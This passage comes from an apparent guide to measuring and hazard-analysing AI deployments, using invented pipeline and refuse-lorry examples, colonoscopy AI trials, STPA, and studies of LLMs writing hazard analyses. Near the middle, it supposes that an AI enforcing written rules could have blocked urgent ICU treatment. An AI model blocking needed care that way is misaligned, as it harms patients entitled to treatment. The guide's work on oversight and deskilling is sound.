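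Data from outside the approval process can tell them apart. Excavation is the most direct check. Finding a defect at all 180 confirmed places would show that the inspectors have not become careless about false flags, while finding sound pipe at 20 would show that they have. The company can also run each new version of the AI on a fixed set of images of pipe whose condition is known. If the AI's results on that set have not changed but agreement has gone up, the cause is either the inspectors or a change in the pipe. Mixing known false flags into the normal work lets the company measure f directly. A colleague who hasn't seen the AI's marks can also read a sample of the same images. If the colleague finds no defect at many places where the first inspector accepted a flag, the company should find out why.

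Agreement is even less useful in advisory mode, where inspectors judge every image and most images are clean. An inspector who makes no mistakes would agree with the pipeline AI on 9,720 of the 10,000 images, or 97.2%. If the AI were broken and never flagged anything, the same inspector would agree with it on 9,800 images, or 98%.

### Measuring something easier than the outcome

The pipeline company wants to prevent leaks, but leaks are rare and slow, so it counts defects found. A substitute measure like this is often the only practical choice, and it works as long as it rises and falls with the outcome. An AI can change that by improving the measure much more than the outcome.

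AI-assisted colonoscopy is the best setting for studying how statistics can overstate success, because researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of it. Doctors want to prevent bowel cancer, but they measure the adenoma detection rate, as the Polish study did. Before AI was introduced, this rate was a reasonable proxy for prevention, because doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer patients who develop cancer between examinations.

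Most trials found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues of 44 trials, in which the rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of the trials, doctors examined the same patient twice in a row, much like an audit of negative results. They missed 35.3% of adenomas the first time without AI and 16.1% with it.

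The gain is much smaller for advanced growths and cancer, which matter most. In the same meta-analysis, the share of patients in whom doctors found either rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology*. An American College of Physicians summary of what appears to be the same work, *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), reports no difference in the number of advanced growths per examination.

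In a Danish trial, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*) had four centres alternate between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. The adenoma detection rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without, a larger gain than in most trials.

| Size of adenoma | With AI (399 patients) | Without AI (395 patients) |
|---|---|---|
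| 1 to 5 mm | 413 | 323 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 63 | 54 |
| 10 mm or more | 63 | 61 |

Of the 101 additional adenomas, 90 were no larger than 5 millimetres. The detection rate gives a tiny adenoma the same weight as a large one. It also counts each patient only once, so finding a second adenoma in the same patient does not raise a doctor's rate. Puig and Pellisé (2026) mention this "one-and-done" problem in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. They also discuss two large trials in people whose stool test had shown blood, a group in which advanced growths are more common than usual. AI did not increase the detection of advanced growths in either trial.

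Results from ordinary practice are mixed even for the detection rate. Hassan, Maselli and Repici (2024), in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients and found detection rates of 44% with AI and 38% without. The pooled relative increase was 11%, with a 95% interval from a 3% decrease to a 28% increase. They conclude that the AI does not improve detection in practice, but their results don't establish this, because the interval includes the 21% relative increase from the meta-analysis of trials.

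A randomised trial is a fairer test of everyday work. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports one with 914 patients at five outpatient centres. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Doctors in most trials knew when the AI was on and may have searched differently because of it. This can't fully explain the higher detection rates, since Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, cite a double-blind trial in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 28% to 34%. They suggest that AI helps most where doctors were already finding fewer adenomas.

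Nobody has yet measured the effect on cancer. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and found no data on deaths or on cancers that appear between examinations, so the only estimates come from models. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100,000 people having a screening colonoscopy. Over ten years, 824 developed bowel cancer without AI and 713 with it, but the interval around that difference includes no effect and some harm. With AI, another 6,366 people needed follow-up colonoscopies, about 57 for each cancer prevented. A more optimistic model cited by Antzoulas and colleagues estimates about 7,194 fewer cancers a year in the United States. Both models depend heavily on assumptions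 about the link between detection and cancer, which is itself in doubt.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), takes a sensible approach to this uncertainty. It allows hospitals to use six systems for four years, provided the companies collect evidence, including detection by size of growth and rates of cancer after colonoscopy. The pipeline company could do something similar by reporting defects by depth as well as by number. Readers could then see if an AI had doubled the number of defects found but nearly all the new ones were specks of surface rust.

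### Leaving out the hard cases

Suppose 500 of the pipeline company's images are blurred. They contain 25 of the 200 defects, and the AI flagged only 5 of those. If the company leaves blurred images out of its statistics, the AI has found 155 of 175 defects, and its reported sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%. The pipe in the blurred images can still leak, even though the company can defend excluding them because nobody expects an AI to read a blurred image.

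Trials leave out difficult cases too, often for good reasons. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting of diagnostic, screening, and surveillance colonoscopy* reports on 497 of 581 enrolled patients, excluding the rest for reasons such as bowels that were not clean enough. Lagström and colleagues excluded patients if the doctor suspected cancer during the examination, so their trial can't show whether AI helps doctors notice a cancer. According to NICE, many trials excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease or an inherited cancer risk called Lynch syndrome, and it is uncertain whether the systems work as well for them.

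Excluding cases distorts a study's results most when the exclusion depends on how the test itself went. Some software also judges whether a growth is likely to become cancerous, and Downes and colleagues found that studies of this function often left out diagnoses that the doctor made with low confidence. This tends to inflate the reported accuracy, because uncertain diagnoses are more likely to be wrong.

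A reader can correct for much of this overstatement by asking how many cases there were in total and how many the statistics include. If the company reports that its AI found 155 of 175 defects "in images of adequate quality", it should state next to that figure that it left out 500 images, and say who inspected the pipe in those images instead.

### Misses that surface late or never

The pipeline company will learn about some of the 40 missed defects when they leak. If each has a 5% chance of leaking in any year, about 2 will leak in the first year, and an analyst who counts only leaks as misses will calculate that the AI caught 160 of 162 defects, or 99%. After five years, about 9 will have leaked and the estimate will be 95%. After ten years, about 24 still won't have leaked and the estimate will be 91%. The estimate gets closer to the true rate of 80% every year, but the company will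 have decided whether to renew the AI long before the estimate reaches it.

Even this works only if someone connects each leak with the old image. The repair crew is likely to record only "corrosion." To count the leak as a miss, somebody has to look up the last image of that stretch, check whether the AI flagged it, and correct the figures for a year that everyone regards as closed. Some misses will never appear because the company replaces the pipe for another reason and scraps it before it leaks.

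The absence of leaks in the first years after an AI goes live is therefore weak evidence that the AI misses little. An audit shows how much the AI misses sooner, because it doesn't depend on a pipe failing.

### Warnings that work and look like false alarms

Statistics can also understate an AI's success. It is easy to check whether a flagged crack exists. A warning about a future event is harder to verify because people act on it, and if they prevent the event, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

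Suppose an AI at the company's pumping stations predicts 50 pump failures in a year. Crews overhaul 40 of the pumps, and none of those fails. They can't get parts for the other 10, and 4 of those fail. A manager who counts a warning as right only if the pump failed will conclude that the AI was right 4 times in 50, or 8%. The vendor may count all 40 overhauled pumps as prevented failures and claim the AI was right 44 times in 50, or 88%.

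The 10 pumps without an overhaul suggest an answer in between. If the missing parts had nothing to do with the pumps' condition, about 40% of the others would have failed without an overhaul. The overhauls would then have prevented about 16 failures, and the AI would have been right about 20 times in 50. With only 10 pumps for comparison, the number prevented could be anything from about 5 to 30. If crews had instead chosen to overhaul the pumps that sounded worst, the comparison would not be fair.

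The manager's figure is more dangerous than the vendor's if he acts on it, because he might have the AI give fewer warnings, and then more pumps would fail. But the vendor's way of counting is also flawed. Most pumps don't fail in any given year, so an AI that issued warnings at random would also score well.

The company can find out without letting pumps fail. The workshop can open each part that crews remove and record how worn it is, ideally without knowing whether the AI or the ordinary schedule prompted the overhaul. For the bin lift on the refuse lorry, there is no part to examine. If a worker steps clear as the lift stops, the log may show a stop with nobody in the danger zone, so someone would have to watch the video of the seconds before the stop.

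## Carrying out a hazard analysis that covers skill and reporting

A hazard analysis of the refuse lorry's bin lift that covers only component failures, such as a dirty camera lens, would miss both loss of skill and overreporting, because neither needs anything to break. The crew's habits can slip a little each month while the camera and its log work perfectly, and no single day's change is large enough for anyone to report. The analyst may even have listed "driver checks mirror" as a safeguard, which was true when the camera was installed, but nobody has checked since whether it still is.

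Space agencies have lost craft in which every part worked. Slides published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, describe a European Mars lander that was designed for an impact at 10 km/h but hit the ground at 300 km/h. A measurement error lasting one second caused the crash, although all components operated as designed. After losing its Hitomi satellite in 2016, also without a simple component failure, the Japanese space agency said, "We were unable to let go of our usual methods".

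Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) warn in *From Silos to Systems* that harm from AI can build up from several issues that different people each considered minor. A driver who skips one mirror check, a loader who doesn't shout and a manager who counts only automatic stops would each consider their own lapse minor.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control rather than broken parts. Its standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the method does not assume how a system will fail, and it can represent people, AI and organisational processes in one model. Both features are useful here because the analysis should cover the crew's habits and the depot's paperwork as well as the camera.

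The analyst begins by defining the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the lorry, the loss is a crushed worker, and the obvious hazard is H-1. An analyst who also wants to cover skill and reporting can add two more:

- H-1: the lift is free to move while someone stands within its reach;
- H-2: the crew is using the lift but could not keep people clear of it without the camera;
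- H-3: the depot's figures show the crew as better protected than it is.

Listing H-2 and H-3 as hazards has a practical advantage, although some analysts would treat them as causes of H-1. In STPA, the analyst turns each hazard into a *constraint*, a condition the system must meet. H-2 becomes "the crew must be able to keep people clear of the lift with the camera off", and somebody then has to ensure that the crew can do this and test it.

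The next step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system. A *controller* can be a person, a machine or an organisation. It takes *control actions* and receives *feedback* about their effects. Thomas (2018) explains in *STPA intro* that a controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, its beliefs about the current state of the process and how that state can change. Feedback keeps those beliefs up to date.

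| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Lift | Stops it | Camera image |
| Driver | Lift | Raises, lowers or stops it | Mirror, loader's shout, automatic stops |
| Depot manager | Crew and lorry | Sets staffing, training and deployment mode | Count of automatic stops, injury reports |
| Regulator | Company | Inspects, orders changes | Injury reports, company's safety figures |

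The driver controls the lift in a loop that takes seconds. The manager controls the crew in a second loop that takes months, which an analysis of the lorry alone would leave out. He decides how much practice the crew gets and whether the lorry may go out with a broken camera. Through these decisions he controls the crew's skill, but he gets no feedback on how well they would manage without the camera. The analyst can report this gap straight away.

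In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions, or failures to act, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving [H-1]". In this format, the analyst must name the controller, the action, the context and the hazard. For each control action, the analyst considers what would happen if it were missing, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong time, continued for too long or stopped too soon.

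| Type | Driver and lift | Manager and crew |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Driver does not stop the lift when a loader steps behind it and the camera misses him [H-1] | Manager does not arrange practice without the camera when the crew has relied on it for a year [H-2] |
| Given when unsafe | Driver raises the lift while a loader is crouching behind it [H-1] | Manager sends out a lorry with a broken camera when its crew is out of practice [H-2] |
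| Wrong time | Driver starts the lift before the loader has stepped clear [H-1] | Manager brings back mirror checks only after an injury [H-2] |
| Wrong duration | Driver keeps the lift moving after the loader shouts [H-1] | Manager ends spot checks of the video after a month, before the crew's habits have had time to change [H-3] |

Finally, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could cause each unsafe control action. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) suggests starting with unfinished sentences for the analyst to complete, for example about what the controller wrongly believes and why, or why it receives incorrect feedback. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists poor feedback, a wrong mental model of the system, and errors or gaps in procedures and instructions as common causes.

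Loss of skill can explain why a driver raises the lift with a loader behind it. After a year of correct stops, he may take a moving lift as proof that nobody is there, so his process model is wrong whenever the camera misses someone. Or he may know the camera is off but have lost the habit of looking in the mirror first, or have forgotten which spots the mirror doesn't show. If the loader has also stopped shouting, the driver has lost a source of feedback.

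Overreporting affects the manager's loop. Suppose the camera stopped the lift 40 times in January and 60 times in December, and nobody was hurt. The manager could report that the system prevented 20 more accidents in December than in January. But loaders may be stepping behind the lift more often because they trust the camera. If so, the figure has improved because the crew has become less careful. The count also leaves out the camera's misses.

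A manager who believes the figure has a reason to cut training in mirror checks. Loaders may then take even less care, the camera will stop the lift more often, and the next report will look better still. The regulator won't necessarily notice, because it judges the depot partly by the same count. An analyst who draws both loops in one diagram can trace the whole cycle.

The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods comes mostly from worked cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* identified causes that an earlier safety argument for the same AI scenario had not made explicit, but the earlier argument was only a sketch and did not aim to be exhaustive. Harel (2026) objects that STPA still assumes people can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. This is a serious problem for loss of skill, because the crew that the analyst interviews before the camera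 is installed will have different habits a year later, and a depot that carries out the analysis only once will have an outdated description of its crew. Rismani and colleagues describe the steps as a cycle to repeat throughout a system's life.

### Other methods

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail and what would happen as a result. One engineer with a parts list can make a useful start and, for the lorry, would find the dirty lens. An FMEA can also cover the steps of a job, but when a driver gradually checks less often, there is no clear moment of failure to enter in the table.

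In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team works through a drawing of a process and combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. At the pipeline company's pumping station, "no flow" through the relief valve would lead the team to the closed isolating valve. But a team may accept "operator responds to alarm" as a safeguard without asking when the operator last did so. The meetings are expensive because, as Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* points out, they take a lot of senior staff time.

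An analyst using SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, divides a person's task into steps, asks how someone could get each step wrong, and looks for conditions that make errors more likely. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* proposes extending the method to work shared with AI. The analyst would also look for deskilling and failed takeovers, and at how often the person has to step in. The post does not test this extension, and it comes from a consultancy that offers such analyses.

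The same post shows why analysts should watch the work before they automate it. In an intensive care unit, nurses sometimes gave urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. They did not want the researchers to tell management because they expected management to ban the practice. An AI that followed the written rules might have blocked treatment that a patient needed. The loader's shout may also be missing from the depot's procedures, in which case an analyst who worked only from the documents would not notice that it had stopped.

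Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start with the points where information passes between a person and an AI. They draw the person and the AI each as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then apply a list of generic failure modes to every exchange between the cycles. For the machine's output, the list covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. For the person, it contrasts using the output as the designer intended with misuse, abuse and disuse.

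Their example is a fictional AI that recommends an order in which aircraft should land. The generic failure "output is unstable" becomes "the recommended sequence is changing frequently", and another becomes a recommendation that the air traffic controller can't understand in time. The analyst then traces how, after several such recommendations, the controller may ignore the AI altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. A company can do this on paper before it buys anything. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, and they mention time-dependency among the aspects still to add. The analyst could therefore miss an exchange that works well today but badly after two years of lost practice.

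| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Failures of individual parts | Harm when every part works; slow change | An engineer's time, which grows with the number of parts |
| HAZOP | Abnormal states of a physical process | Decline in the people listed as safeguards | Long meetings of senior staff |
| SHERPA | Errors in particular tasks, including takeovers | Managers' decisions and misleading statistics, unless the analyst includes those tasks | Observing and interviewing the people who do the work |
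| Larwood and colleagues' method | Misunderstandings between a person and an AI | Change over time; loops outside the immediate team | Detailed diagrams of each exchange |
| STPA | Unsafe control and missing feedback, including in management | Scenarios that nobody imagines; how likely each one is | Expert time and much documentation |

None of the sources compares the methods' costs on the same system, so the last column can't show which is cheapest. A company that already has an FMEA or a HAZOP can keep it for the equipment, draw the two control loops around it, and use SHERPA for the few tasks that people would have to take over at short notice.

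### Prompts from the UK government's toolkit

A company without a safety engineer could begin with *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit*, which UK Government Communications published in June 2025. The toolkit grew out of the introduction of Assist, a generative AI tool for government press and communications staff. It sorts unintended consequences into six categories: quality assurance; a mismatch between task and tool; perceptions and emotions; workflow and organisation; ethics; and human connection and overreliance on technology.

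Each category comes with questions, and several concern skill. These include whether staff know the subject well enough to tell if an output is accurate, whether they will have time to check, and whether managers might cut or change a team because of what they assume the AI can do. The toolkit also prompts users to consider whether the tool could erode skills that people would need if it became too expensive or an attack made it unavailable. Its suggested remedies include plans for working without the AI and regular comparisons of AI-assisted decisions with those that people make alone.

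The toolkit gives less attention to reporting. It recommends reliably measuring the AI's effects on quality and efficiency, and includes a question about how quickly anyone would notice harm. But it has no questions about whether the AI's own records are true or whether the organisation's statistics leave out the AI's misses, so a user would have to add both.

The toolkit's process is easy to copy. The Assist team listed over 100 possible risks, reduced them to 33 priorities, gave each category to one person and met for 45 minutes every fortnight. It chose the priorities by judging how likely and how severe each risk was, and admits that both are hard to anticipate. A team doing safety-critical work should not drop a fatal hazard from its list because workshop participants guessed that it was unlikely. UK Government Communications also say that the guide is better suited to tools that staff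 use directly than to automated systems that run in the background, and the bin lift camera is closer to the second kind.

### Letting a language model write the analysis

STPA takes so much expert time that analysts may want to hand the work to a language model. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. For less than two dollars, the model helped them list 1,159 hazards, which they reduced to 50 by merging similar ones under human supervision. They found some hazards they would not otherwise have thought of, but did not measure how many of the 50 were valid or how many important hazards were missing.

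Tests of how well large language models perform hazard analysis have given mixed results. In Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT apply STPA to automatic emergency braking and electricity demand management, and concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to apply systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers.

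Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same process drawing to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning, and the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet, of which about 7 to 13 would be valid at those rates. A company that judged the worksheets by their similarity to an expert's would have greatly overestimated their quality. The study appeared in February 2026, but its two GPT models date from 2024.

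*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry, all concerning a vehicle that accelerates when it should not. It tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. The models had to describe each hazard and rate its severity, how often the situation arises, and how well people could avert the harm. These three ratings determine the safety level that the car's design must meet.

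The models were very good at naming who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of events leading to the accident. GPT-5.5 did best on the final safety level, with a macro-F1 of 0.261. Macro-F1 gives rare and common levels equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models classed 41.0% of cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, compared with 14.9% when they weren't asked to.

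The models were especially poor at judging whether the driver could avert the harm. A simple rule based on whether a driver was present and how far away the other road user was did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. An analyst who studies loss of skill has to make much the same judgement about whether a person could still prevent the harm. Wu and colleagues covered only one malfunction and did not test the strongest models available when they published, so a newer model may do better. Even so, a company should have people make this judgement, based on tests of its own staff.

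*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model to build scenarios from reports to a NASA database. Drawing on real incidents may make the scenarios more realistic, but they may still miss gradual skill loss because the reports depend on somebody noticing an event. A crew that has slowly lost a skill may have nothing to report until it needs that skill.

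### The Competence Shadow

An incomplete AI analysis could also make reviewers worse at finding what is missing. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this happens in four ways. Reviewers think about the system in the terms the AI's list uses. They spend most of their time checking the listed items instead of looking for omissions. When they find something the AI left out, they may doubt themselves and drop it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the review.

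Siddique turns this into a formula. Let *q*ₐ be the share of safety issues that the AI finds, *q*ₕ the share that an unaided person finds with enough time, *s* the share of that ability left after the first three effects, and *t* the share of the normal time allowed. If a person reviews the AI's draft, the share of issues found is

*q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ₐ) × *s* × *t* × *q*ₕ

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of the issues and that a person working alone finds 85%. The three effects leave 80%, 30% and 70% of the reviewer's ability, so *s* is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.168. The review gets 60% of the normal time. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or 68% of the issues, which is less than the 85% the person would find alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working.

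| Way of working | Analysts | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 1 | 85% |
| AI writes the draft, a person reviews it | 1 | 68% |
| People and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88% |
| People do the analysis, AI handles formatting and cross-references | 1 | 84% |
| A person finishes a list, then AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

Siddique states that these inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison also favours some of the alternatives. The 88% comes from three analysts, who by the same formula would find almost as much without the AI. The 90% assumes that the person has the full time for the first list. With 60% of the time, as in the review of the AI's draft, the result would be about 67%. Siddique also says that reviewing the AI's draft matches a person working alone only if the AI finds at least 74%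 of the issues, but the paper's formula gives 84%.

The model also assumes that reviewers keep every valid issue the AI finds, and it leaves out the time they lose on invalid ones, which made up most of the scenarios in the test by Lee and colleagues. Its percentages are therefore no basis for choosing a way of working, but the argument behind it is plausible. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A sensible precaution is for the team to write its own list of hazards before anyone opens the AI's, and to allow as much time as it would have had without the AI. Writing the list also lets the analysts practise a skill they could otherwise lose.

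The AI tool itself belongs in the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. The paper's own tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The tool also records the model version and a digital fingerprint of each prompt and response. These measures help a reviewer trace entries and spot missing ones, but they don't show that an entry is true or reveal a controller that the model left out of the control structure.

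### The record for each hazard

Whoever writes the analysis, the company needs a record that someone can act on later. Seven fields are enough for each hazard. The entries for H-2 and H-3 on the refuse lorry might read as follows.

| Field | H-2: crew could not manage without the camera | H-3: figures overstate the crew's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mode | Develops in autonomous mode, does harm in AI-off mode | Autonomous |
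| Cause | Driver and loader check less because the lift stops by itself | Depot counts automatic stops but not misses |
| Time to appear | Days or weeks for attention, probably months for habits | First monthly report |
| Sign | Fewer mirror checks on video | Video of someone behind the lift with no automatic stop |
| Control | Practice in the yard with the camera off and a dummy behind the lift | Review of a random sample of lifts, including those without a stop |
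| Owner | Depot manager | Safety officer who does not report to the depot manager |
| Review date | Three months after the camera goes live, then every six months | Every three months, and after each software update |

The mode field needs care because a hazard can develop in one mode and do harm in another. A company that reviewed only the current mode would find that the crew works safely with the camera on, but could miss harm that occurs when it is off. The time a hazard takes to appear is usually an estimate at first, but it still helps the company set the review date, since a check after two weeks would probably miss a change that takes months.

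The sign must come from a source other than the figure in doubt, so the depot can't use the number of automatic stops as its sign for H-3. The owner needs the authority to act on the sign, for instance by taking a lorry off the road. For H-3, the owner should also be someone whose performance doesn't look better when the camera stops the lift more often.

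## What to look for in each deployment mode

The analyst has to go through all five deployment modes, including any the company expects to use only briefly. In the examples below, the pipeline company, its figures and its accident are invented. The hospital, railway, air traffic and robotaxi cases are documented, though the railway and air traffic systems may be automated without AI.

| Mode | What one inspector practises in a year | Who knows the true state of the pipe | The analyst's question |
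|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Reads 1,000 images unaided | Crews, wherever they dig | Which images did the company leave out of the trial? |
| Advisory | Reads 1,000 images with the AI's marks | Crews, where an inspector records a defect | How many defects do inspectors find that the AI did not mark? |
| Approval | Judges 40 flagged images | Crews, where an inspector confirms a flag | Who last opened an image that the AI did not flag? |
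| Autonomous | Looks at about 10 images that the AI could not classify | The crew on site, if anyone asks them | What evidence in a closed case came from outside the AI? |
| AI-off | Reads as many images as time allows, unaided | Crews, where an inspector records a defect | How many images can today's staff read in a week, and how well? |

### Shadow mode

A vendor can make an AI look better by choosing the test images. Suppose the vendor tests the pipeline AI on 1,000 images, half of which show a defect. The AI flags 400 of the 500 defects, its usual 80%, and 12 of the 500 sound stretches, its usual 2.4%, so 97% of its flags are right. On the company's own images, where only one in fifty shows a defect, the same error rates mean that 40% of its flags are right. Leaving out the new pipe coating, which accounts for 30 of the 40 defects the AI misses, would also make the AI look better. If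 all 160 defects it finds are on older coatings, it misses only 10 there, and its sensitivity on those coatings alone is 160 out of 170, or 94%.

Live data can differ from test data even when nobody selects the images. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent deployment (the hospital term for shadow mode) in the spring of 2020. Patients got worse within four days after 10.1% of the 375 live examinations, compared with 20.3% in the test data. Other things being equal, a smaller share of the system's warnings would be correct in live use than in the test.

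A silent trial can also uncover an unsuspected fault. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it caught 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 69% of the others. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the treating doctors its predictions. It flagged all 523 kidneys, so it caught every one that needed surgery but cleared none of the others. Reporting only its 100% sensitivity would have hidden this failure.

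The new patients were younger and had more obstructed right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side changed almost nothing. The model failed mainly because it had been trained on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUROC from 0.50, the score for guessing, to about 0.85. In a second silent trial after retraining, the model caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but cleared only 54% of the others, compared with 69% in the original test. Part of that difference comes from where the cut-off fell, since a model that catches more cases usually raises more false alarms.

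The value of such a trial depends on how well the AI's answers are checked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most papers reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the AI's output against the patients' actual conditions. The papers also focused less on how staff would work with the system. These trials lack clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

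For the pipeline company, the trial is also the last time its inspectors routinely work without AI, so it is the best time to measure their unaided skill. Suppose crews dig wherever the inspectors or the AI reported a defect, and find that the inspectors caught 170 defects and the AI 160, with 136 caught by both. The inspectors therefore caught 85% of the AI's defects. If they also caught 85% of all defects, the total is 170 / 0.85 = 200, and 6 defects escaped both. This estimate is only valid if the two readings are independent. If the defects that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, the real total is higher.

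If crews dig only where an inspector reports a defect, they will never confirm the 24 defects that only the AI found, and the trial report will count them as false alarms. A more awkward problem with these defects is that an evaluator must speak up when the AI flags a dangerous crack that an inspector has passed, but an inspector who expects such warnings is no longer working unaided. The evaluator can avoid this by opening the AI's file only after the inspector has signed off on the image, and by scoring the inspector's first answer.

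Shadow mode doesn't reduce inspectors' practice, but managers' expectations about what comes next can. If the trial goes well, the company may cancel this year's trainee post because it expects the AI to do the work soon. The unfilled vacancy is then the earliest sign of skill loss, appearing long before anyone's test score changes.

### Advisory mode

Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child later had surgery. As long as the surgeons did not see the AI's predictions, their decisions were an independent check on it. Once surgeons see the predictions, a child may have surgery partly because the AI predicted it, and the AI will appear to be right more often.

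The pipeline company loses its independent answer in the same way when the AI's marks appear on the inspectors' screens. The inspectors now confirm all 160 defects that the AI marks and find 20 of the other 40. Because they have found 100% of the defects the AI marked, the calculation that gave a total of 200 in shadow mode now gives 180, which leaves out the 20 defects that everyone missed. A manager could truthfully report that, of the 180 known defects, the AI marked 160, or 89%, and the inspectors found every one.

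The marks have helped, because the inspectors found only 170 defects on their own. But of the 40 defects that the AI missed, the inspectors found 34 in shadow mode and now find 20. The marks draw their attention, so an inspector who has checked a marked weld on the left of an image may miss a crack on the right. An experiment on doctors' eye movements, cited in the Polish colonoscopy study, found a similar effect. At first this is only a lapse of attention, but inspectors who search less also get less practice at searching.

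Even in shadow mode, the whole team found fewer than three defects a month that the AI had missed, which is too few to reveal a change quickly. The viewing software may show a change sooner if inspectors start spending less time on unmarked images. Shorter viewing times are a good reason to test the inspectors, though they alone don't prove that inspectors are missing defects, since some clean images need only a glance.

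### Approval mode

In approval mode, an inspector judges places the AI has flagged instead of searching for defects himself, and the feedback he gets changes how he judges. If he confirms a false flag, a crew digs, finds no defect and probably complains, whereas nothing happens for years after he rejects a real defect. An inspector who learns from these results will reject more and more flags, even though the mistakes he hears about are the less serious ones. If managers instead measure how many flags he reviews per hour, he may start to confirm everything.

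The analyst shouldn't assume that approvers always become too trusting. A useful early sign of poor judgment is a wide difference between inspectors who receive similar flags, such as when one rejects 30% and another 70%. At least one of them is making many mistakes, but the company's records won't show which one, because they list every rejected flag as a false alarm even though nobody has dug there to check.

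American railways use a version of approval mode that preserves more of the inspector's work. Equipment on trains measures the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails. Under a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025), a qualified person reviews each fault that the equipment reports and can reject it only by finding an error in the data. Every other fault counts as a defect, and someone then measures it on the track. Railways that use the waiver must still inspect the track visually once a week instead of twice. This halves the minimum amount of searching, whereas a pipeline inspector loses 96% of his images.

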